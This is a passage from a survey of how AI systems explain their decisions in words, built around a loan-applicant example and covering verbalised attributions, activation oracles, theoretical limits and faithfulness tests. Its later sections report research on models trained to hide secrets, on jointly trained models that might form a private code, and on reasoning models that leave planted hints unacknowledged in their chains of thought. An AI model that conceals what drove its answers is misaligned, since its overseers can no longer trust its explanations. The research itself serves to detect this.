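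Researchers have also taken explanations from documents written for other purposes. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) describes a dataset of 38,003 chest X-rays paired with explanations that software extracted from radiologists' reports. This saves the cost of hiring annotators, but the radiologists did not write the reports to explain a model's decisions. The software could identify no evidence in about 15% of the explanations. For instance, "Findings most consistent with moderate pulmonary edema" names a diagnosis without giving a reason.

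Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that training on such sentences produces explanations that reflect the annotators' reasoning instead of the model's. The difference is clearest when the model is wrong, since a radiologist's report on a healthy lung can't contain the model's reason for finding pneumonia there. Their system, WeNLEX, therefore uses as few as five human-written explanations per diagnosis, mainly as a guide to style. A second program turns each generated explanation into an image, which is fed to the original classifier. Training penalises the explanation if the classifier's internal features for this image differ from those for the real X-ray, or if the classifier changes its diagnosis, whether or not the original diagnosis was correct. This ties the text to the classifier, but the result also depends on the program that draws the images. An explanation that only names the disease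 might do fairly well if the program draws a typical case.

### Asking the model itself

A large language model can explain its own decisions in writing without special training. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a student's record and told it to predict whether the student would pass or fail and then explain the prediction. They also had it predict from census records whether people earned more than a certain amount. They ended the instructions by asking for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

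The prediction was the same under all three instructions for 55 of the 58 students and 56 of the 58 people in the census data, but the style of the explanations changed considerably. Explanations were forceful because the researchers had asked for that, not because the cases were clear-cut.

Whether the reasons can influence the answer also depends on which the model writes first. A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the text before it. In an after-the-fact explanation, the model has already written the answer, "fail", when it starts to write the reasons. Those reasons can't have influenced the answer, and the model is likely to write ones that fit it. In a chain of thought, the reasons come first and can affect the answer. But the model still has the whole input record, so it may reach the answer without using those reasons.

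In both cases the explanation draws on the record, the prompt and whatever the model has learned about how people justify such judgements. It may misquote the record or cite an entry that did not affect the decision, and only tests on the model can show whether it is faithful to how the model reached that decision.

### Turning scores into sentences

A verbalised attribution starts from scores that another method has already calculated. A program could insert the loan applicant's leave-one-out scores into a fixed template:

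"The model estimated a default risk of 0.80. The entries that raised it most were existing debts (0.25), late payments (0.18) and time in current job (0.06)."

A language model with the same scores and the applicant's form might write:

"Your application is high risk, mainly because you owe a lot relative to your income and have missed several payments. You also started your job recently, so your earnings may not be stable."

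The second version is easier to read but less accurate. The applicant had two late payments, not several missed ones. The scores do not show that the model compared her debts with her income, and the remark about unstable earnings is the language model's guess at why a new job might matter.

Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, compared these two approaches on classifiers of film reviews and news articles. They point out that the sentences can be faithful to the scores even if the scores are not faithful to the model. A template ensures only that the sentences match the scores, so the bank could accurately describe scores that are misleading.

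A template also leaves things out, because a sentence that listed every score would be unreadable. Feldhus and colleagues' program searches for short groups of high-scoring words, joins neighbouring ones into phrases and inserts the best into patterns such as "The words … are most important." They measure how much of the attribution remains with

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|},$$

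where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $M$ is the set of words mentioned. If the absolute scores for the thirty loan entries add up to 0.70, the three entries in the template have a coverage of 0.49/0.70, or 70%.

For the rewrites, GPT-3.5 received the text with a score in brackets after each word. It mismatched words and scores more often when they were listed separately. Even with the bracketed scores, it called "group" and "growth" important in one news article, although they were among the lowest-scoring words. In a film review, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

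GPT-3.5 also misread negative scores in more than a quarter of the film reviews. When a classifier labels a review negative, a word with a negative score counts against that label, so it is probably a word of praise. GPT-3.5 sometimes treated such a word as a sign of negative opinion. In 48% of the film explanations and 90% of the news ones, it also added associations that were not in the scores, such as a link between certain words and positive emotions.

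A second language model can check the explanations that the first one writes. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o both to write narratives from SHAP scores and, in a separate step, to grade them. For one house, GPT-4o was given a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07, and a second floor of 983 square feet with a contribution of 16,216.99. It wrote that the living space raised the predicted price by about $16,400 and the second floor by about $16,200.

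The grader checks each narrative for accuracy (no wrong values or directions) and completeness (no missing entries, values or directions). It also grades what Zytek and colleagues call fluency, by comparing the narrative's style with up to five handwritten examples. A program grades conciseness by counting words. A narrative gets full marks up to a set number of words per entry and zero at twice that number. Developers can have the system show an ordinary chart instead when a narrative's grade is too low.

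The accuracy and completeness grades each matched human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives. Agreement would probably be lower on new narratives, because Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the grader's instructions on these same 50 until agreement reached at least 95%. Elsewhere, the grader gave zero for accuracy to a narrative that correctly reported two scores as evidence that a mushroom was poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o graded cautiously because the subject was dangerous.

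They also found a trade-off between style and accuracy. Every grade in the table has a maximum of 4.

| Examples given to the writer | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| One handwritten | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| One handwritten, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| Five handwritten | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |

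The generated examples had already received top grades for accuracy and completeness, which may be why adding them helped. Grading errors may explain some of the lost accuracy. In one set about PDF files and malware, the handwritten examples used phrases like "the large total size", and the narratives modelled on them scored zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that the grader rejected such phrases because it lacked information about typical file sizes. But the writer lacked it too, so the low scores were partly justified.

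### Writing the explanation before the prediction

Engineers can also make the decision depend on the explanation, a design called explain-then-predict. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation from the two sentences and another to choose the label from that explanation alone.

The new design reduced label accuracy from 84% to just under 82%. The explanations improved, with 50% correct in the basic version and 64% in a version that could focus on particular words while writing, though these two percentages come from only 100 test pairs. Camburu and colleagues also chose these networks for the quality of their explanations but the earlier one for its label accuracy, so the new design may not account for all of the improvement. They conclude that a correct label from this system is more likely to rest on the right reasons. But labels were correct more often than explanations,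 so some correct labels must have come from faulty or incomplete explanations.

Like a filter, this design guarantees that a person can read everything the deciding stage received. But a filter only copies words from the input, while a written explanation can contain anything, including false statements about the input. If the bank used this design, the first network might write "she has missed six payments", and the second would refuse the loan because of payments she never missed. The explanation would correctly show the applicant what the second network used, even though it was wrong about her finances.

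This design also has the same loophole as filters, because the first network receives the full input and can reveal the answer through its wording. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the human explanations alone, it identified the label 96.83% of the time. That is partly because a good explanation makes its conclusion clear, but phrases like "implies" and "doesn't mean" can be enough to identify the label. The first network could therefore choose a label by a shortcut and then write a sentence with the matching phrase. Camburu and colleagues trained the two networks separately, which makes a private code between them less likely but doesn't help with this problem, because these phrases are already ordinary English.

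### Putting activations into words

The methods described so far explain a decision from its input or output. Another approach starts from activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model calculates between receiving text and producing more. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. They built on LatentQA, a 2024 method, by adding more varied training data.

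To use an activation oracle, a researcher runs the target model on some text and copies activations from one of its middle layers. The oracle, a further-trained copy of the same model, receives a prompt with placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds the copied activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

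The fraction rescales $v$ to the same length as $h$, so that neither outweighs the other. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples whose answers they could get from the original text. In some examples, the oracles had to answer questions about instructions that the target model had received, and in others they had to give the words just before or after the copied activations.

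The correct explanation of a model's activations is usually unknown, so Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that researchers had trained to hold particular secrets. When a model had been trained to hint at a word without using it, the oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On hidden instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Karvonen and colleagues also taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. The trained models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, though Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the models' activations did not hold the facts robustly.

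An oracle may also succeed by using only information that is already in the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles for Qwen3 models can infer the words near an activation and paraphrase them, which anyone with the transcript could do. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when asked for details, they confidently made things up.

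Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems with better training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and ask a question about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their own set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also asked the oracle for each secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. This raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left only 19% of the cases. Bauer and colleagues say the oracles still hallucinate frequently, and reading the chain of thought often provides the same insight.

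A newer method does not need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work from the AI company Anthropic, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original $h$ and the rebuilt version $\hat{h}$. They measure success by

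$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions contain much of the information in the activations. But the objective doesn't require readable English, and two models that train together could in principle develop a private code, like the selector and predictor in a filter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising large departures from that style.

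They also tested whether the descriptions related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The change worked about half the time, often producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone because it shows that the activation affected the output. Descriptions can still include false details. For a text about a dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to themes that recur across neighbouring words.

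### Access, cost and tracing a sentence to its source

The loan applicant, the bank and the company that built the model have different access to it, so they can't all use the same methods. Anyone who can send prompts to a language model can ask it for a self-explanation. Verbalised attributions need attribution scores, which the bank can calculate but the applicant can't. Outsiders can read activations or use gradient methods only if the model is open.

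Templates need the fewest resources once the scores exist. Feldhus and colleagues produced template explanations for 25,000 film reviews in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. Explingo's narratives cost about 0.38 cents each, including grading. Karvonen and colleagues needed 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters, and 90 hours on a newer processor for a model with 70 billion. Training on human explanations needs less specialised hardware, but someone has to write or extract the explanations, and a new task may need a new set.

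Templates are also the easiest to check, because each phrase corresponds to a score and each score to an entry on the form. A reader can compare a self-explanation with the form, but has no record linking it to the calculation behind the decision. A description of an activation is even harder to check, because the reader can compare it only with a list of numbers. For a language model's rewrite, the bank could keep the scores and have a program check every figure in the letter against them. The program would catch a wrong number, but not the added remark about unstable earnings.

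## Theoretical limits of each form

Even if every figure in the bank's letter matches the attribution scores, and the scores contain no sampling noise, the letter can still mislead the applicant about how to get a loan, because two models that follow different rules can produce the same scores. The bank can state the rule in a sentence, but it can just as easily state a false rule.

### Two rules, one highlight

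Take again the model that refuses a loan only if the applicant has both a missed payment and high debt. A second bank's model refuses anyone who has either problem. Both banks refuse an applicant who has both. With a spotless customer as the baseline, each factor has a Shapley value of 1/2 at the first bank. At the second bank, whichever factor arrives first triggers the refusal and the other adds nothing:

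$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same calculation gives 1/2 for the debt, so the two banks would send her identically shaded forms.

| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the missed payment | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Score for the high debt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Decision if she pays off the debt | Approved | Refused |

If the first bank writes "both were needed", she knows that paying off the debt will get her the loan. If the second writes "either was enough", she knows that it won't. She can't tell from the shading whether paying off the debt would be enough.

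The tie depends partly on the method. Leave-one-out gives each factor 1 at the first bank and 0 at the second, but it would also give two zeros for a model that ignored both factors. SHAP with its usual baseline, the average applicant, also separates the rules. It gave 0.675 and 0.275 at the first bank, and with the same mix of applicants it gives each factor 0.225 at the second. But to work out the rule from those numbers, she would need to know how common each problem is, which the shading on a form doesn't show.

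Whatever the baseline, a highlight reduces the model's behaviour on more than a billion combinations of entries to thirty numbers. Scores for pairs of entries recover some of the lost information. In the loan example, the effect of the two factors together, minus their separate effects, is +1 at the first bank and −1 at the second. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores can fail even on very simple functions if some of the features are correlated, and it also favours scoring groups of features. But as with pairs of words, there are too many groups to show on a form.

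In images and other signals, a highlight may not show which property of the marked region mattered. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, gives the example of a highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat's trace. The network might have responded to the wave's height, its shape or the length of the interval that ends with it, and a cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network would prefer one label to the other.

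### What the impossibility theorem proves

The applicant's question about paying off debt concerns a counterfactual input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied how well attribution scores can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each entry, each entry gets the score that its own function would get alone. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, have these properties.

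The problem is easiest to see in a model with one entry. Suppose a model estimates risk from debt alone, the applicant owes $20,000, her risk is 0.30 and the average risk is 0.20. Completeness then fixes the score for debt at 0.10, whether risk rises or falls with debt around $20,000. The values for applicants far from her can keep the average at 0.20 in either case. One therefore can't tell from the score whether paying off $2,000 would lower her risk or raise it. Linearity extends the argument to models with many entries.

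Now consider any procedure that uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of the model near her case, such as "risk rises with debt" and "risk falls with debt". Its sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it gets each description right, both taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

which a coin toss also achieves, with 0.5 for each.

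The theorem assumes that the entry can vary around its present value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. A single distant training example is enough. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem therefore does not apply if the user knows that the model is a plain weighted sum, which most methods describe correctly. It also does not cover yes-or-no entries like those in the two-bank example, which need the separate argument above, or plain gradients, LIME or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradients are reliable for very small changes, but a person who wants a loan is usually planning a larger one.

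The result concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still work well on many models, but a user who has only the scores can't tell whether theirs is one of them. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising an entry would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that entry. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was near chance.

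SHAP scores correctly divide up the difference between this applicant and the average one. Arguably, they were never meant to predict the effect of a change, but people do use them that way. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

They propose running the model on the changed inputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a small change to the pixels matters, with no false alarms. Answering the applicant's question takes only one more run. The bank can lower her debts by $2,000 in the input and report the model's new decision in a sentence.

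### Limits that sentences share

That sentence would be accurate about only one other application. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much such a report reveals about the model as a whole. They start with all the models that fit the decision and keep only those that also fit the explanation. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its members can fit random labels.

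By this standard, most common forms of explanation are uninformative for models that may be arbitrarily complex. A gradient is uninformative if the model's output might contain tiny, steep ripples, because the gradient may describe a ripple instead of the overall trend. SHAP scores are uninformative when the model may be a decision tree of any depth, and so are "anchors", if-then rules that hold for most cases similar to the one in question. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions in general. Anchors and counterfactuals are normally written as sentences, so putting an explanation into words doesn't avoid the problem.

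An explanation that is "uninformative" in this narrow sense can still be useful. A true counterfactual identifies an application that the bank would approve, which may be all the applicant wants, even if it reveals little about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues also show how to make explanations informative. The developer can guarantee that the model is simple (for example, that its trees are shallow) or that its output changes only gradually. Otherwise, the developer can guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a stated region around the case.

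Correlated entries limit any explanation that ranks causes. If income and rent rise and fall together, two equally accurate models may rely on them in different proportions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. Rankings that are faithful to each model will differ, so they aren't stable, and a ranking that leaves the two entries unordered isn't complete. Software has checked the proof, but this confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. *Signal or noise?* found a related instability in practice. Networks trained on the same heart recordings from different random starting points all performed well, but the correlation between their highlights averaged only 0.52. A bank's letter naming the "main reason" for a refusal also ranks causes, so the reason given could change each time the bank retrained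 its model.

### How little a short sentence contains

A sentence can state the rule that the highlight hid, but only if the rule is short. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses a counting argument: there are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ computer programs of at most $k$ bits, so they can describe fewer than that many models. A letter of 200 characters is about 1,600 bits. An application with thirty yes-or-no entries can be filled in about a billion ways, so specifying an arbitrary set of decisions would take about a billion bits. Most such sets have no short description. Trained models are more regular than arbitrary sets of decisions, but a large one may still follow far more rules and exceptions than a letter can hold.

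The letter also doesn't show how much it leaves out. "Because your existing debts are high" would fit a model in which debt alone was decisive, one in which debt mattered only together with the late payments, and one in which debt was the largest of five causes. A shaded form at least shows all thirty entries, so the applicant can see that her late payments are listed and ask about them.

In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023), Small, Xuan and colleagues designed questions to test whether readers notice such gaps. Participants read that a bank rejected a loan request because of the applicant's income of €42,000. They then judge whether income was the strongest factor, and whether raising the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision. They can answer "can't say", which is correct for the repayment question because the explanation doesn't mention repayments. The paper distinguishes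 readers who know what an explanation lacks from those who don't. It proposes the experiment but reports no results.

Finally, a sentence need not have any connection to the model. An attribution method has to run the model or read its internal numbers, but anyone can write "both were needed" without doing either. Günther and colleagues class an invented explanation as trivial, however plausible it sounds, because it rules out no model. They also class an explanation as trivial if it only repeats the output. For example, "We refused you because your score was below our cut-off" is faithful but gives the applicant almost no information. To justify saying "both were needed", the bank would have to run its model once without the missed payment and once without the debt, and get an approval each time.

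### Would a complete explanation be the model itself?

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would equal the model, so the original model would be unnecessary. Any other explanation must be inaccurate somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

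Rao proves a version of this claim. He measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that makes the same decisions, and shows that any significantly simpler explanation must differ from the model on some inputs. A large network can be simple by this measure. If a network with a million parameters had learned only to refuse people with both a missed payment and high debt, one sentence would explain it completely. Rudin could accept this example, since she would advise replacing the network with the sentence. But no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program, so the bank can't tell from the size of its network how short a complete explanation could be.

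The argument also depends on treating an explanation as a substitute for the whole model, but many explanations cover less than that. "You would have been approved without the late payments" explains one decision, and it can be exactly true even if it is useless for predicting what happens to anyone else.

A related reply is that an explanation only has to be right about the cases the reader cares about. Rao proves that an explanation of a limited region can be much simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate there. The applicant cares about the applications she could realistically make in the next two years. If her debts can take 21 values between zero and $20,000, she can have zero, one or two late payments, and she applies in any month from her fourth to her twenty-fourth in the job, there are 1,323 combinations. The bank could run the model on all of them and write a rule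 that is correct for every one, even if the model treats farmers or company directors in ways that no letter could summarise.

This answers Rudin's objection only if the bank does the checking and tells the applicant which changes the rule covers. It also doesn't help a regulator, who cares about every applicant. A rule that correctly predicts decisions may still be wrong about their basis. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS and used race as an input, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, so a rule based on race could match many of the predictions without reflecting how COMPAS calculates them.

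Her own solution, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts, is that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. For predicting arrests, she reports that three rules about age and past crimes were as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Her argument is strong in courts and banks, where the data consists of a few meaningful entries. It is weaker for large language models, which have no known readable equivalent, so their users must still choose between imperfect explanations.

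### What readers add

Even a true sentence about one decision can mislead, because people infer more from an explanation than it states. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by listeners' expectation that a speaker will cooperate, which includes giving as much information as they need, saying only what there is evidence for, and staying relevant. If an applicant's debts and late payments were each enough for a refusal, and a clerk tells her only that her debts were too high, she will conclude that the debts were the only obstacle, because a cooperative clerk who knew that the late payments were also enough would have mentioned them.

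A template that always prints only the highest-scoring entry breaks the expectation that an explanation omits only what the reader doesn't need to know. An applicant who sees no mention of her late payments assumes somebody decided she didn't need to know about them, when nobody considered the question. The bank can correct this by adding "Your late payments would also have led to a refusal." On a shaded form, she may similarly infer that a pale entry didn't matter, and the bank can correct that only by adding a written note.

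People also leave causes out on purpose. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* draws on Tim Miller's survey of social-science research, which found that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the alternative was drinking nothing. If the alternative was tea, a better answer is that he hates tea. An explanation that covered every possible alternative would be too much to take in, so people choose one alternative, often without saying which.

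If the loan applicant asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her, the answer may include her debts and her late payments. If she asks why it refused her but approved her brother, who owes just as much, the answer is only the late payments. A short sentence can therefore give her what she needs, if the bank knows which comparison she has in mind. Attribution methods also make a comparison, but it is harder to see. SHAP compares the input with a baseline, and LIME compares it with a large set of altered inputs, some of which may not be readable text.

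Jacovi and Goldberg show that a highlight can help explain why a classifier chose one label rather than another that the reader picks. In one example, a classifier assigned a business article about faulty Siemens phones to science and technology. Their software first found the longest part of the article that the classifier would have labelled "business", which was everything except the headline. It then searched for the fewest extra words that would bring back the mistake, and found that adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough. This tells a reader why the classifier chose science and technology over business, which ordinary shading would not have revealed.

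Readers also attribute intentions to systems. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 1944 experiment in which people who watched moving geometric shapes described them as having emotions and purposes. Similarly, a user who notices that a translation system always translates "doctor" as masculine may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers tend to take highlighted text either as a summary, which the system made before deciding and which contains everything it relied on, or as evidence, which the system selected afterwards to support its decision.

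How readers interpret a highlighted selection affects which complaints they can justify. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two systems that filter a long, mixed review of a book holder and call it positive. One filter passes only the word "nice", while the other passes a longer selection that a reader could take for a summary. A customer claims that the product's sturdiness made no difference to the verdict. The longer selection appears to let the customer check this claim. The word "nice" does not, because the filter must have classified the review before choosing that word, and sturdiness may have influenced the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation must be faithful and must also work the way its readers assume. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it,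 and that attributing intentions can make an interpretation more plausible without making it more faithful.

Some of these inferences are about the world rather than the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME, gradients and counterfactuals can all give weight to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose repayment depends on regular salary, but the loan form has fields for total income and last year's bonus. If bonuses are unrelated to both salary and repayment, a good model will subtract the bonus from total income to recover the salary. Highlighting the bonus is then faithful to the model, and so is the sentence "your bonus counted against you". But an applicant or loan officer could easily conclude from either that people with bonuses are less likely to repay loans, which is false.

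A loan officer needs some knowledge of her own to recognise a model's mistakes from an explanation. Chen and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about what readers already know or believe about the task, explanations can improve their understanding of the model's decisions but not of its errors. An explanation computed from the model contains no independent information about who will repay. If the bank's model marks down applications filed on a Sunday, an accurate highlight or sentence will reveal this, but the officer can recognise it as a mistake only because she already knows that the day of the week has nothing to do with repayment.

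## Tests of whether an explanation is true of the model

The bank can experiment on its model to learn a good deal about whether the applicant's letter or shaded form is faithful, which it can't determine by reading them closely. Changing her debts should change the output if the explanation names them, and changing her postcode should make little difference if the explanation leaves it out. Most tests of faithfulness use this idea, though researchers apply it differently to highlights and to sentences.

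### Deleting the highlighted part, or keeping only that part

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for highlights in text. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it receives the input $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted part. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

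where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the highlighted part. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model has lost what it relied on. Sufficiency should be low, because the highlighted part alone should lead to nearly the same output. The second name is confusing, since a lower score means that the highlight is more sufficient.

Suppose the bank's model gives a refusal a probability of 0.80, and the highlight marks the applicant's debts and late payments. The probability falls to 0.35 without those two entries and to 0.72 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is then 0.45 and sufficiency is 0.08, both good scores. If the highlight marked the filing date and the employer's name instead, the probability might be 0.78 without those entries and 0.30 with only those entries. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02 and sufficiency would be 0.50, both poor scores.

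A highlight has to do well on both measures. Suppose the highlight marks only the debt at the bank that refuses people only if they have both high debt and a missed payment. Deleting the debt reverses the refusal, so comprehensiveness is a perfect 1, but the debt by itself doesn't lead to a refusal, so sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible score. At the bank where either problem is enough, the same highlight scores 0 on both, which is perfect for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness. In each case, one of the scores is perfect even though the highlight leaves out the missed payment.

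Many methods give every word a score instead of picking a fixed set. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. They also scored a random ordering of the words for comparison. The table gives their results for a BERT-based film-review classifier that had an F1 score of 0.97.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
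|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how much it uses each word. The words with high attention weights matched the ones people had marked more closely than any other method's words did, but deleting LIME's words affected the classifier more than deleting those words. LIME's words matched people's only slightly better than a random selection would, so a reader comparing the two highlights by eye would probably have picked the less faithful one.

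LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven tasks in the collection. Part of that advantage may come from the test itself, because LIME scores words by deleting them and the test also deletes words. Sufficiency scores, where lower is better, should be compared with the score for random words. On the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, the best score was 0.389, which is poor on its own but better than the 0.487 for random words.

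The usual objection to these measures, and to attribution methods that delete words, is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. The classifier's confidence may then drop because the text is strange, even if the missing words didn't matter. The comparison with random deletion only partly solves this, because removing "the" and "of" damages a sentence differently from removing its adjectives. Some researchers retrain the model on texts with the highlighted words already removed, so that texts with gaps resemble its training data. But the retrained model may learn to use substitutes for the missing words, as a credit model may when trained without postcodes, in which case its behaviour is weak evidence of what the original model relied on.

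### Scrambling the model

A saliency map that is faithful to a network should change when the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways on image models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until all of them were random. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess at new images, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained one.

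Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both checks. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised many of a model's layers and found that the Integrated Gradients map for one photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. The signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, were no longer related to the original ones, but someone looking at the map could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Its output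 looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much failing the first check shows, reporting that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a map may mark that object for almost any network. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both marked the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. So Guided Backprop may be more useful than it seemed in 2018. Passing the check also proves little, since a map could change every time the network changed and still mark the wrong region.

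The first check does not work directly on a language model's explanations of its own answers. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so scrambling them would leave the model unable to write a coherent explanation to compare with the original.

### Planting a cue

Deletion doesn't work well for explanations written in sentences, because they may paraphrase the input or give a reason that isn't in it. Researchers instead plant a cause for the model's decision and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023.

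Suppose the bank uses a language model to assess applications and adds a line to the prompt: "The branch manager thinks this one should be refused." The model approves 200 applications without the line, but refuses 50 of them when the line is included. The line very probably changed the answer in those 50 cases. If 20 of the 50 explanations mention the manager's opinion, the rate of acknowledgement is 40%. The other 30 may cite debts and late payments convincingly, but they omit something that affected the decision.

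Researchers have applied the test mainly to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, acknowledged the planted hints in 74.8% of the responses they influenced. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others reported 39% for the same model. *Lie to Me* suggests three reasons for the gap: its hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the language model grading the responses counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement.

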